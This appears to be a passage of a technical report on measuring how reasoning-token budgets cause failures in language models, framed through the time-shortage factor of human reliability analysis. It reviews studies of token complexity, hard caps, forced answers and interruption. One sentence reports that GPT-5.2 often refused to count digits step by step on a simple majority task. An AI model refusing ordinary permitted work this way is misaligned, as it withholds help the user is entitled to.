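Lee and colleagues tested models from 2024 that typically wrote a few hundred tokens. Reasoning models now write thousands, so the study's figures are mainly of historical interest. More recent studies look for the minimum within a single long trace. Zhai and colleagues cut traces short and forced the model to answer, as *LLM Complexity* did. They used 1,880 correct traces from four reasoning models and cut each one after every step. Their estimate is the length of the shortest beginning that led to the right answer.

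The minimum part of the reasoning trace needed was usually very short. Between 61% and 93% of the steps came after it, depending on the model and test. In six of the eight combinations of model and test, the median trace needed only its first step. One DeepSeek-R1 trace ran to 86 steps although the first was enough, while another, on converting numbers between bases, needed all 45. Harder questions needed more steps. For DeepSeek-R1, the average minimum rose from 1.6 steps at the easiest level of MATH-500 to 19 at the hardest. Many standard questions may be so easy that a shortage of reasoning has no visible effect until the budget is almost zero.

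The estimate also depends on which model answers from the unfinished trace. On MATH-500, 91% of the steps in Qwen3-30B-Thinking's traces were unnecessary when Qwen itself gave the answer, but only 31% were unnecessary when GPT-4o-mini answered from the same text.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, used a similar method, mainly on questions with images. On 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of open-ended questions, models had the right answer partway through a trace but a wrong one at the end. This conflicts with the threshold rule of Lee and colleagues, under which it should never happen, because an output that has passed the threshold only gets longer.

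Both studies take the model's first correct answer, which may be right by luck if the model has to answer at 30 different points. Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky answers should be most common in multiple-choice questions, where they found the effect to be weaker. That is a good argument against luck as the whole explanation, but it doesn't remove the bias, because the first success out of many attempts will always tend to come early. An analyst can reduce this bias by asking for several answers at each cut and requiring most of them to be right.

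Bian, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *TRiMS*, estimate the minimum number of tokens without cutting traces. They sample many complete solutions to a question and take the length of the shortest correct one. This length falls and then levels off as the number of samples grows, and they define the minimum as its limit. A good estimate takes 256 to 512 samples per problem. Their proof that the limit exists relies only on the fact that the shortest length can't rise as samples are added or fall below zero. If a model has even a tiny chance of guessing the answer outright, a large enough sample will contain that guess, so the level stretch of the curve is more informative than the limit.

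*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) seems to contradict the idea of a threshold. Across ten reasoning models, it found that shorter traces for the same question were more often correct. The two findings probably differ because the traces were short for different reasons. Lee and colleagues prompted the model to leave things out. Without such a prompt, a trace is often long because the model followed a line of reasoning that failed, and the share of these failed steps predicted errors better than length did. So the claim that exceeding the threshold guarantees success looks wrong. The rule's other claim, that too few tokens lead to failure, has held up better, and the comparison with time shortage depends on that claim.

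### Lower bounds from theory

Unlike an experiment, a mathematical proof can rule out a shorter solution that nobody has found, but only for a simplified model of the system. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) use a model called the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO) to prove lower bounds on the number of tokens a task requires.

BAPO limits how much information a language model can bring together to produce one token. Wherever the text is split, information from the first part can reach the second only through a summary of $a$ bits and at most $b$ individual tokens that the model looks back at. Each reasoning token is the result of one such step and becomes part of the text that later steps can use.

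Tomlinson and colleagues study three problems:

- majority, which asks whether a string of $n$ binary digits has more ones than zeros
- triplet matching, which asks whether any two numbers in a list add up with the last one to a multiple of a given number
- reachability, which asks whether a network has a path from one point to another.

For the first two, the number of reasoning tokens $c(n)$ must grow at least in proportion to the input length $n$. This is written $c(n) = \Omega(n)$, meaning that $c(n) \ge kn$ for some constant $k > 0$ and all large $n$. For reachability, the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to the number of connections in the network.

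In the proof, Tomlinson and colleagues take any procedure that supposedly uses fewer tokens and construct two inputs with opposite correct answers. At every step, the procedure's summary and the tokens it looks at are identical for both inputs, so it writes the same reasoning and reaches the same answer, which must be wrong for one of them.

The theorems assume that the limits $a$ and $b$ stay fixed as the input grows and that the model has no tools, such as the ability to run code. They also assume that the procedure has to be right on every input of a given size, so a model that only has to be right on most inputs might need fewer tokens. The vocabulary can't grow much faster than the set of symbols in the input, since otherwise a single token could store a whole running count. Because the constant $k$ is unspecified, an analyst can't use the result to work out whether 500 tokens are enough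 for a list of 100 numbers.

It also does not cover every problem. The number of reasoning tokens needed to check whether two strings are equal does not grow with the input. In a task where each entry in a table points to another, following a chain of $k$ pointers takes about $k$ tokens, however large the table is.

Tomlinson and colleagues also ran the three problems on GPT-5.2, with inputs of up to 101 items (for reachability, up to 101 points in the network). With reasoning on, the model was nearly always right, and its token use grew roughly linearly with input size. With reasoning off, its accuracy quickly fell to the level of random guessing. They then kept the internal reasoning off and told the model to reason in its visible answer, using a set number of words. For triplet matching and reachability at the largest size, 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy, while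 200 words brought it close to perfect. Majority gave no clear result because the model often refused to count digit by digit.

This lower bound is the nearest theoretical counterpart to inadequate time in SPAR-H. A fixed token budget eventually becomes too small as inputs grow, whatever the model writes. But SPAR-H treats failure as certain when time is inadequate, while the theorem guarantees only that a model with a budget below the bound will answer at least one input of that size incorrectly. The model may still answer a particular input correctly, and on yes-or-no questions it would be right half the time by guessing.

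### One budget, two HRA levels

Using natural length instead of token complexity can completely change the HRA level. Natural length here is the model's average output length when asked to think step by step. The next table, calculated for this report, uses Lee and colleagues' averages for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and sets the budget at two thirds of the natural length.

| Test | Natural length | Budget (two thirds) | Token complexity | Budget divided by token complexity |
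|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 133 | 18 | 7.4 |
| MMLU-Pro Math | 324 | 216 | 59 | 3.7 |
| MATH-500 | 373 | 249 | 105 | 2.4 |

If the requirement is the natural length, every row is at SPAR-H's "barely adequate" level for diagnosis, which has a multiplier of 10. If the requirement is the token complexity, every budget is more than twice what the task requires. This would count as "expansive" time, which has a multiplier of 0.01, if we ignore SPAR-H's 30-minute minimum, which has no equivalent in tokens. The multiplier for the same budget therefore differs by a factor of 1,000 depending on which definition of the requirement is used.

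SPAR-H's levels for action may suit token complexity better, because they also start from close to a physical minimum. On that scale, the GSM8K budget counts as "extra" time, with a multiplier of 0.1, and the other two budgets are closest to nominal. Questions also vary around these averages. A GSM8K question with a token complexity of 150 could not be solved in 133 tokens, even though the average question needs only 18.

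Natural length is much easier to measure because it requires only one run per question and no answer key. It corresponds to the average required time in SPAR-H's definition for diagnosis. But natural length includes padding, so a budget that was ample by this measure can become too small when a new version of a model spends longer rechecking its answers, even though the questions are no harder.

Token complexity is closer to the ordinary meaning of "required", and only a minimum can mark the point below which success is impossible. But estimating it takes many runs per question, and the result depends on whether the analyst uses short prompts, cut traces or repeated sampling. It is also hard to act on because, as Lee and colleagues note, a prompt that achieved it would have to produce a solution of exactly the right length for each question, and nobody knows that length in advance.

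Whether natural length or token complexity is more useful depends on the kind of limit. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) describes a trace in which the model reached the right answer after 500 tokens and continued for another 452. If the limit is set at two thirds of the total, about 635 tokens, a forced answer can use the result the model already has, but a hard cap may leave no answer to mark. For a hard cap, the analyst should therefore compare the budget with natural length. A typical solution length can also be read off a curve of accuracy against the cap, as *Think More or Read More?* (2026) does. For a forced answer or an instruction to be brief, token complexity is the better guide to where failure becomes certain. In either case, it helps to report the ratio of the budget to each figure.

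A third definition avoids some of these difficulties. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) defines a minimum sufficient budget for a whole test as the smallest budget at and above which the model keeps at least 95% of its uncapped accuracy. This resembles an amount of time that is long enough for nearly every crew. On both GSM8K and MATH-500, the minimum was 256 tokens, the smallest budget tested, so the true figure may be lower. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, there was no such budget, because some runs reached an answer and others never did, however many tokens they had.

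## Measuring a hard cap that can leave no answer

A hard cap covers the reasoning trace and the answer together, so a long trace can use up the room for the answer. With a cap of 512 tokens, a model that uses 500 for reasoning has only 12 left for the answer. Nie and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy the coupling tax.

The measurement used models whose reasoning can be turned off. Having the same model answer directly under the same cap shows how much of its failure rate comes from the reasoning rather than the questions. With reasoning off, the model's answers to grade-school problems still averaged about 150 tokens, enough for a short worked solution.

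### Finished and unfinished runs

Every run either ends by itself within the cap or reaches it. Let $F(b)$ be the share of runs that finish within a cap of $b$ tokens, which is the probability that the natural length is at most $b$. Let $a_c$ be the accuracy of the finished runs and $a_t$ the accuracy of the unfinished ones. Out of 1,000 questions, $1{,}000\,F(b)$ finish and a fraction $a_c$ of those are right. The other $1{,}000\,(1-F(b))$ hit the cap and a fraction $a_t$ of those are right. Adding the two and dividing by 1,000 gives

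$$\text{accuracy}(b) = a_c\,F(b) + a_t\,(1-F(b)).$$

With a cap of 512 tokens, the model Qwen3-8B finished on 37.4% of the GSM8K questions. It was right on 99.0% of those and on 31.8% of the rest:

$$0.374 \times 0.990 + 0.626 \times 0.318 = 0.370 + 0.199 = 0.569.$$

The observed accuracy was also 56.9%. The formula is the law of total probability, so it must hold when all three quantities come from the same runs, and the match is not evidence for it. The formula is useful for locating the failures, and here almost all of them were in runs that hit the cap.

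Both $a_c$ and $a_t$ depend on the cap, because the runs that finish early are mostly on easier questions. We therefore can't conclude that the model would score 99% if every run could finish. At 2,048 tokens, about 93% of runs finished, and overall accuracy was 93.1%.

### Results on grade-school problems

Nie and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on all 1,319 questions in the GSM8K test set. They used the most probable next token at every step, which removes most of the chance variation between runs.

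| Cap | Accuracy, reasoning on | Runs that finished | Mean tokens | Accuracy, reasoning off | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 18.0% | 1.4% | 255 | 87.5% | 146 |
| 512 | 56.9% | 37.4% | 460 | 93.1% | 152 |
| 2,048 | 93.1% | About 93% | 744 | About 93% | 153 |

Reasoning only caught up at 2,048 tokens, where it used almost five times as many tokens for the same accuracy. The median natural length with reasoning on was 540 tokens, so a cap of 512 was about 95% of what a typical run needed. Judged by average required time, that is hardly a shortage, yet the model failed on 43% of the questions.

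The figures are less certain than 1,319 questions would suggest. Another run at 512 tokens scored 65.2%. On MATH-500, the same model with the same 2,048-token cap scored 44.0% on one type of graphics processor and 54.8% on another. Nie and colleagues attribute differences of 5 to 10 points to rounding in the hardware's arithmetic, which can change an early token in a trace and everything after it. An analyst should repeat the measurement on the hardware the system will use.

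An earlier paper, *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), found that answering directly can outperform reasoning first when both use similar numbers of tokens. When the cap cut off a reasoning trace, the researchers prompted the model for a final answer, so they did not test a pure hard cap, which can leave no answer.

### Larger models and harder tasks

The next table gives some of Nie and colleagues' other results. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and they used five that involve no mathematics, such as tracking objects as people swap them.

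| Model | Test | Cap | Accuracy, reasoning on | Accuracy, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | GSM8K (120 questions) | 512 | 60.0% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | GSM8K (1,319) | 512 | 15.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | GSM8K (1,319) | 512 | 18.4% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | GSM8K (200) | 4,096 | 87.5% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 (500) | 2,048 | 54.8% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 (500) | 4,096 | 71.0% | 68.6% |
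| Qwen3-8B | BIG-Bench Hard (1,187) | 512 | 45.8% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | BIG-Bench Hard (1,187) | 2,048 | 86.0% | 75.1% |

The data fit a difference between model generations better than an effect of model size. Nie and colleagues conclude that the loss grows with size, because larger models write longer traces. Only 0.7% of the 27B model's runs finished within 512 tokens. However, the 9B and 27B models, which both belong to the newer Qwen3.5 generation, lost about the same amount. The 8B and 32B models also share a generation, and their accuracy at 512 tokens was almost the same even though one is four times as large as the other.

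Harder problems need a higher cap before reasoning improves accuracy. On MATH-500, reasoning began to help somewhere between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. In the lower-scoring run at 2,048 tokens, accuracy fell from 81.4% on the easiest level to 21.6% on the hardest. Tasks within BIG-Bench Hard also differed widely. When tracking swapped objects with a cap of 256 tokens, the model was correct 0.8% of the time with reasoning on and 88.8% with it off. At 2,048 tokens, the figures were 99.2% with reasoning on and 94.8% with it off. On questions about causes, accuracy at 2,048 tokens was still slightly lower with reasoning on.

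A tighter cap also lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model built on a different base from Qwen. It scored 19.9% on GSM8K at 256 tokens and 59.6% at 512. The model has no setting that turns reasoning off, so there is no direct-answer score for comparison.

### How far a small pilot can predict the curve

An analyst can use the formula to forecast accuracy at other caps by estimating its terms from a small sample. Nie and colleagues drew 20 random pilot samples of 50 GSM8K questions each and used them to predict accuracy across the range of caps. The root-mean-square error averaged 3.48 percentage points.

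That is surprisingly good, because scoring 50 questions directly at the 512-token cap would have a standard error of about 7 points. The most likely explanation is that the pilots supplied only the run lengths, while $a_c$ and $a_t$ came from the full test. An analyst who has only the 50 questions should expect larger errors.

Forecasts get worse when the accuracy of unfinished runs changes with the cap. On BIG-Bench Hard, this accuracy hardly changed between 512 tokens (27.5%) and 2,048 (28.3%), and the forecast for the higher cap was off by 0.8 points. On MATH-500, it roughly doubled from 17.8% at 1,024 tokens to 36.5% at 2,048, and the forecast was off by about 12 points. A pilot can reasonably show whether most runs will finish under a proposed cap, but an analyst who needs a failure rate for a risk estimate has to measure it at that cap.

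### Missing answers and wrong answers

Unfinished runs could be right 31.8% of the time because Nie and colleagues' software took the last number in a response when it found no answer in the expected format. Even in the middle of a calculation, that number is sometimes the correct answer, but few working systems would accept an answer chosen this way.

This table divides the 512-token runs into four outcomes. We calculated it from the paper's published percentages, and it does not appear in the paper.

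| Outcome at 512 tokens | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Finished, right | 37.0% |
| Finished, wrong | 0.4% |
| Unfinished, salvaged answer right | 19.9% |
| Unfinished, salvaged answer wrong or missing | 42.7% |

For the same model under the same cap, the failure rate is 43.1% if answers salvaged from unfinished runs count and 63.0% if every unfinished run is a failure. The higher figure applies to a system that rejects incomplete responses.

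Nie and colleagues also report that accuracy drops below 6% without any salvage. This doesn't confirm, as they claim, that unfinished traces rarely contain a readable answer, because 37.0% of runs finished with the right answer and needed no salvage. The strict scoring probably rejected every response without an explicit "Final answer" marker, including finished ones. Only 6.1% of responses had the marker, and 93.8% of those were correct, which would give an accuracy of 5.7%.

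To separate missing answers from wrong ones, an analyst should record three things for each run:

- why generation stopped (the model's own end marker or the cap)
- whether a complete answer follows the end of the reasoning
- whether that answer is right.

The reason a run stopped isn't enough to establish whether its answer is missing. A run can hit the cap during a closing remark, after giving its full answer, or partway through the answer, so that 125 becomes 12. A truncated answer should count as missing, although automatic scoring would probably treat it as wrong.

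The distinction is hard to recover afterwards in the results of Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* They tested models on 14 basic tasks, such as sorting a list or finding its median, with 42,000 generated problems for each open model. Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, scored 72.2% with an average of 6,066 tokens and 53.5% with a cap of 1,024 tokens. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a variant that writes more, fell from 69.5% to 44.3% with the same cap. Plain Phi-4, without the extra training in reasoning, scored 78.9% with 379 tokens.

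Under the cap, Phi-4-reasoning averaged 1,013.5 tokens, so nearly all of its runs must have reached the limit or come very close. More than half were still marked correct. When the scoring software found no answer in the requested box, it could take one from the last lines of the response, so some of these correct answers may also have been found that way.

The prompts asked for the answer in a box, so the separate score for following instructions probably reflects how often the model gave one. For Qwen3-8B, this score fell from 91.6% to 42.3% under the cap, while accuracy fell from 82.1% to 28.4%. The two drops are similar, as we would expect if the new failures were mostly missing answers. For Phi-4-reasoning, the instruction score fell by only 6 points and accuracy by almost 19, which suggests wrong answers rather than missing ones. The same cap can apparently cause different kinds of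 failure in different models.

### Commercial models at a fraction of their usual length

*Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) sets limits relative to each model's usual token use, which is closer to how SPAR-H defines available time. The study measured how many tokens GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 used without a limit on questions from AIME, the mathematics competition, and then allowed 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that.

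With half its usual tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% when it reasoned and 53% when the prompt told it to answer without reasoning. With 30% of its usual tokens, it scored 7% and 47%. At the tightest limit, Gemini 3 Flash scored 17% with reasoning and 67% without. The limits barely lowered Grok 4.1's scores, which were 80% to 90% at the 30% limit and 83% at the 10% limit. At 10%, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored zero with reasoning.

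Su and colleagues don't state how many questions they used. The percentages are all consistent with 30 questions, the number in one year's AIME. If they used 30, DeepSeek's 17% and 53% are 5 and 16 correct answers, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 7% to 34% and 36% to 70%. The difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

The paper also doesn't name the setting used to impose token limits or explain how responses that hit them were scored. It suggests that incomplete reasoning misleads a model into giving a worse answer than it would have given directly. However, a cutoff that left no answer would produce the same scores. The data can't distinguish these explanations without a count of the missing answers.

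The scores without reasoning raise a further doubt. Each condition had a limit based on its own usual length, so DeepSeek had half its usual tokens even for a direct answer. An AIME answer is a whole number of at most three digits, so cutting a bare answer in half should have ruined it. Either the model was writing more than the answer or the limit wasn't a simple cutoff. Grok's results would also make sense if the limit did not cover all of its reasoning, though Su and colleagues leave the cause open. The contrast between models is worth testing again under a documented cap, but it is too poorly specified to derive a multiplier from.

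### An unfinished run as a warning

The software around a model can detect when a run has hit the cap, even without knowing the right answer. In Nie and colleagues' 512-token test, runs that finished within the cap were 99.0% accurate, compared with 31.8% for runs that hit it. Only 0.4% of all questions produced a finished run with a wrong answer, which gives no sign of the error. IDHEAS-ECA similarly separates running out of time from making a mistake.

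Finishing is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the questions are harder. On MATH-500 with a 2,048-token cap, only 78.7% of finished answers in the lower-scoring run were correct, and there was no warning that the others were wrong. An analyst should measure the accuracy of finished runs on the task at hand instead of assuming the 99% figure applies.

A system can use the warning to trigger a fallback. Suppose it discards every unfinished run at 512 tokens and asks the same model again with reasoning off. Direct answers were wrong on 6.9% of all the questions. Even if all those errors fell among the unfinished runs, the fallback would add $62.6 - 6.9 = 55.7$ points. With the 37.0 points from finished runs, total accuracy would be at least 92.7%, up from 56.9%. This bound is calculated from the published scores, not from a test of such a system. It shows no gain from reasoning,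 since direct answers alone scored 93.1% with a third of the tokens.

Nie and colleagues tested the opposite order. Their system first tried to answer directly within 256 tokens. It finished on 88.8% of the questions and got 94.4% of those right. It then sent the other 148 questions to a second attempt with reasoning. When that attempt was capped at 512 tokens, overall accuracy was 86.0%, slightly worse than the 87.5% from keeping the direct answers. In a related test with a cap of 2,048 tokens, overall accuracy rose to 93.3%. The second attempt helps only if it has enough tokens to finish, and the questions that need it tend to have long traces.

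### A separate budget for the answer

Another remedy is to reserve tokens for the answer. *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) divides the total budget $c$ into $t$ tokens for reasoning and $s$ for the answer. If the model is still reasoning after $t$ tokens, the software forces it to start its answer, which can use up to $s$ tokens. On mathematics problems, this method beat both plain truncation and the budget forcing of Muennighoff and colleagues.

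The possible gain follows from the earlier formula. Finished runs stay as they were. For unfinished runs, the accuracy $a_e$ of an answer from the partial trace replaces $a_t$, so the gain is

$$(1 - F(t)) \times (a_e - a_t).$$

It is large when many runs hit the limit and their traces already contain most of the solution.

Nie and colleagues measured this gain on MATH-500 by comparing two systems. Both tried a direct answer first and then reasoned about the questions that remained. When the reasoning hit its limit, one system searched the unfinished text for an answer. The other gave the text back to the model, turned reasoning off, and allowed up to 256 tokens for an answer (512 in the 27B test).

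| Model | Reasoning limit | Shared budget | Separate answer budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2,048 | 55.0% | 67.2% | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 71.8% | 74.0% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4,096 | 45.0% | 79.5% | 34.5 |

In a pilot with 106 questions on which every trace hit a limit of 1,024 tokens, the separate budget raised accuracy from 10.4% to 35.8%. The size of the reserve also matters. With 512 tokens for the answer and a retry if the first attempt gave no clear result, the 8B model's gain at 4,096 tokens was 6.4 points instead of 2.2. The extra step requires the model to process its own trace again, which the count of output tokens leaves out. Including those tokens raised the average for the stronger version from 2,645 to 3,931.

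Nie and colleagues argue that switching reasoning off matters more than the extra tokens, since a model left in reasoning mode tends to spend them on more reasoning. One of their tests seems to support this. On GSM8K, reserving 256 of 512 tokens for the answer gave 56.0%, the same score as with no reserve, while a second pass with reasoning off gave 67.6%. But the runs with and without the reserve also had identical average lengths and reached the cap equally often. That is hard to explain if the reserve stopped reasoning at 256 tokens, so it may never have taken effect.

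Reserving tokens for the answer can't make up for reasoning that the model hasn't done. Xu and colleagues found that DeepCoder-14B, a programming model, scored below 10% on the coding test LiveCodeBench with less than about 4,000 tokens in total, even with separate budgets for reasoning and the answer. They then trained it to write solutions from interrupted reasoning. The retrained model scored 37.3% with about 1,000 tokens each for reasoning and the answer, and 47.0% with 4,000 for reasoning, compared with 58.4% when it had no tight limit.

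## Measuring answers forced from unfinished reasoning

If the software makes the model answer when it reaches the limit, every run ends with something to grade. Most of the remaining failures are then wrong answers rather than missing ones, so they are better evidence of how much the lost reasoning mattered. However, models sometimes keep reasoning after the software tries to stop them.

### Budget forcing

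Muennighoff and colleagues introduced budget forcing in January 2025, together with s1-32B, a model they trained on only 1,000 worked examples. The method lets the model reason for up to $b$ tokens, then inserts the end-of-reasoning marker and, optionally, the start of an answer. The model continues from there to give its answer. If the model finishes reasoning sooner, nothing is inserted.

A generous limit can even raise a model's score. With a limit of about 30,000 tokens, s1-32B could make a best guess on questions where it was stuck in a loop. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions, rose from 56.6% to 57.6%, a difference of about two questions.

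Adding "Wait" to lengthen s1-32B's reasoning raised its score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) later found in *The Markovian Thinker* that the same method lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on that test from 29.3% to 24.6%.

The failure rate is affected by whether the software opens the answer box after closing the reasoning. Opening it makes the model commit to an answer at once, when it could otherwise write a short solution first. *OS-Pruner* (2026) describes a polynomial multiplication problem where the model's reasoning trace covered the method but left the product to be worked out in the answer section. Forcing a bare answer can therefore cause an error even when the trace is complete. An analyst can check for this by forcing an answer at the end of the full trace, then comparing scores at shorter budgets with both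 that score and the ordinary one.

### Seven models at fixed budgets

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, measured forced answers from seven reasoning models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3.8 Flash. They tested each model on five multiple-choice tests: GPQA-Diamond, SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions from many disciplines), MMLU-Pro (a broad general test), and the medical tests MedQA and MedXpertQA. The 35 model-test pairs had 15,377 runs in total.

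They collected the full runs in September and October 2026 and cut the saved traces afterwards. They kept the answer from any run that had finished within the budget. For the rest, the model had to answer from the trace up to the cut. The table gives the average over the 35 pairs, with each pair counted equally.

| Reasoning budget (tokens) | Mean accuracy | Points below the full run |
|---|---|---|
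| 0 | 53.4% | 23.5 |
| 500 | 65.5% | 11.4 |
| 1,000 | 70.1% | 6.8 |
| 1,500 | 71.7% | 5.2 |
| 2,000 | 73.1% | 3.8 |
| 4,000 | 75.0% | 1.9 |
| 8,000 | 76.2% | 0.7 |
| 16,000 | 76.8% | 0.1 |
| Full run | 76.9% | 0 |

The first 500 tokens closed about half of the accuracy gap between no reasoning and full reasoning, while raising the budget from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens added only 0.6 points. Accuracy did not collapse at any budget. Even with no reasoning tokens, the models were right more than half the time, well above random guessing.

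The figures for the larger budgets may be slightly too low because, when Wang and colleagues had no forced answer from the exact cut, they used one from an earlier point in the trace. At 8,000 tokens, about 35% of the forced answers came from an earlier point, on average 600 tokens before the cut. At 1,500 tokens, all the forced answers came from the exact cut.

At 32,000 tokens, forced answering scored 77.2%, slightly better than the full run. The full-run score counts 68 runs without a valid answer as failures, and forcing a guess can turn some of them into correct answers, as it did for s1-32B.

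### The questions that a budget affects

The averages combine tests on which the same budget had very different effects. The second column of the next table is this report's own average of the seven models' published shares.

| Test | Runs finished within 1,500 tokens | Full run | Forced at 1,500 tokens | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 36% | 88.3% | 72.9% | 15.4 |
| SuperGPQA | 50% | 66.3% | 59.7% | 6.6 |
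| MMLU-Pro | 73% | 86.1% | 84.3% | 1.8 |
| MedXpertQA | 36% | 48.9% | 47.5% | 1.4 |
| MedQA | 80% | 95.1% | 94.1% | 1.0 |

On MedQA, the failure rate rose by one percentage point, from 4.9% to 5.9%, which is a relative increase of a fifth. On GPQA-Diamond, it more than doubled, from 11.7% to 27.1%.

One reason for the contrast is that most MedQA runs finished before the limit. That can't be the whole explanation, because the limit cut off as many runs on MedXpertQA as on GPQA-Diamond but lowered the MedXpertQA score by only 1.4 points.

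The two tests also differ in when the reasoning becomes useful. Wang and colleagues gave unfinished traces to Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that picks one of the listed options without writing any text, and compared its choices with those it made from the question alone. On MedXpertQA, the first tenth of the trace raised Jev's accuracy by 8.6 points. On GPQA-Diamond, the first tenth made no real difference (a loss of 0.4 points), while text from the end of the trace raised accuracy by 10.9 points. A cut at 1,500 tokens would often remove the part of a GPQA-Diamond trace that helps.

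Difficulty had a similar effect within SuperGPQA. Forcing answers at 1,500 tokens lowered accuracy from 69.1% to 67.5% on the easy questions, from 67.7% to 63.1% on the middle ones and from 61.0% to 45.4% on the hard ones.

About 42% of the runs reached the 1,500-token limit. The answers forced from these runs were right 56.4% of the time, compared with 71.7% for all runs. Questions that take longer are also harder, so this 15-point difference does not measure how much cutting the reasoning short lowered accuracy.

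A fairer comparison is with the models' answers to the same questions when they can finish. The published averages allow a rough estimate. Runs that finished in time kept their answers, so the whole loss of 5.2 points comes from the runs that were cut off. These are about 45% of all runs when each pair counts equally, so their accuracy fell by about 12 points. Without the limit, the models would have answered roughly 68% of these questions correctly instead of 56%.

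Overall accuracy predicts how often a system will fail under that budget, if its questions resemble those in the test. The drop in accuracy on questions whose reasoning was cut off is closer to what an HRA multiplier describes, because SPAR-H applies the multiplier to crews that are short of time, without averaging over crews that have plenty.

### The effect of how the software asks

The loss also varied between models. At 1,500 tokens, DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 2.5 points on average and GPT-OSS 120B lost 10.1. Trace length could explain much of this difference, since the median trace on GPQA-Diamond was 852 tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 4,005 for GPT-OSS 120B. But Qwen3.8 Flash had a median of 6,089 and lost only 3.3 points on average.

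The way Wang and colleagues obtained the answers may also have contributed. For five of the models, including Qwen3.8 Flash, they sent the question and the unfinished trace in a new request with reasoning turned off. They told the model that the trace was its own work and had been cut off, and allowed it 48 tokens for an answer and a confidence rating. GPT-OSS 120B and GLM-5.3 Flash instead continued directly from the closed trace, after the word "Answer:", with a limit of 4 tokens.

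Comparing forced answers with Jev gives some idea of how much this mattered. Jev was more accurate by 2.9 points for the five models given the fuller request and by 7.2 points for the other two. No model was tested both ways in the main comparison, so the difference between these gaps could come from the models themselves.

Some of the failures seem to come from the answering step rather than from missing reasoning. When Jev and the original model both read the same last 1,000 tokens before the cut, Jev was right on 65.0% of the cut questions and the original model on 57.0%. But Jev also did much better when given only the question (68.0% against 53.4% over all the tests), so it may have relied on its own knowledge more than on a better reading of the trace. Either way, an analyst needs to measure failure with the same method of forcing answers that the finished system will use.

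### Reasoning that continues in the answer

An answer limited to 4 or 48 tokens leaves almost no room for reasoning. Many tasks need longer answers, in which a model can keep reasoning.

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, interrupted models at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of their full traces. Their main tests used Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2 on grade-school problems, MATH-500, AIME and the programming problems of LiveCodeBench. In the instructions, the researchers told the models that an interruption might come, but not when.

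Accuracy was mostly higher when the interruption came later. The exception was Magistral, which sometimes did slightly better on AIME and programming when interrupted than when left to finish. In a separate check on mathematics with Qwen3-8B, waiting until the end of a paragraph to interrupt made little difference, so the losses don't come from stopping the model mid-sentence.

Wu and colleagues also grouped the AIME runs by the length of the full trace, as a rough measure of difficulty. For all three main models, interruptions had almost no effect in the group with the shortest traces. In the middle groups, accuracy fell clearly as the interruption came earlier. In the group with the longest traces, the models were often wrong even without an interruption, so they had little accuracy left to lose. This is compatible with the large loss on SuperGPQA's hard questions, where the models were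 right 61% of the time with full reasoning and so had more accuracy to lose.

On AIME and LiveCodeBench, early interruptions led to much longer answers, in some cases ten times as long as those from uninterrupted runs. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage. In one of their examples, a model had to write a program that decides whether closing a road would lengthen the shortest route between two towns. The answer begins as an ordinary program but turns into a long series of comments, in which the model proposes a condition, tests it on the sample data, finds that it fails and tries another. A computer ignores comments when it runs a program, so the model can keep reasoning in them without breaking the answer's format.

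In mathematics, opening the answer box for the model made answers shorter but less accurate, which suggests that the reasoning that had leaked into the answers was helping the model get them right. In programming, forcing the format had little effect, because the models could still reason in code comments.

Leakage means the nominal budget understates the real one. Suppose a model normally writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, and the software interrupts it after 3,000 tokens. If the answer then runs to 5,000 tokens (ten times its usual length), the model has used 8,000 tokens in total. The nominal budget was 30% of the usual reasoning, but the model produced 76% of its usual output. Similarly, a crew required to report its diagnosis after 20 minutes might keep investigating for another half hour while writing the report. An analyst who plots accuracy against the nominal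 budget will overestimate how well the model performs under time pressure.

Shorter reasoning doesn't eliminate the leakage of reasoning into answers. Wu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with Chain of Draft, which makes a model reason in terse notes. When the reasoning was interrupted 30% of the way through, answers were 1.38 times their uninterrupted length on AIME and 6.27 times on LiveCodeBench. Within a model family, smaller models tended to leak more.

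Leakage can also make the score ambiguous. Qwen3-1.7B had to work out Caroline's age, given that Chris is 4, Ben is two times older than Chris, and Caroline is three times older than Ben. The software interrupted the model and opened the answer box, and the model wrote 12. It then added a step-by-step explanation and a second box containing 24, the intended answer. A scoring program would mark this response wrong if it read the first box and right if it read the last, but only the first box reflects what the model could do when the budget ran out.

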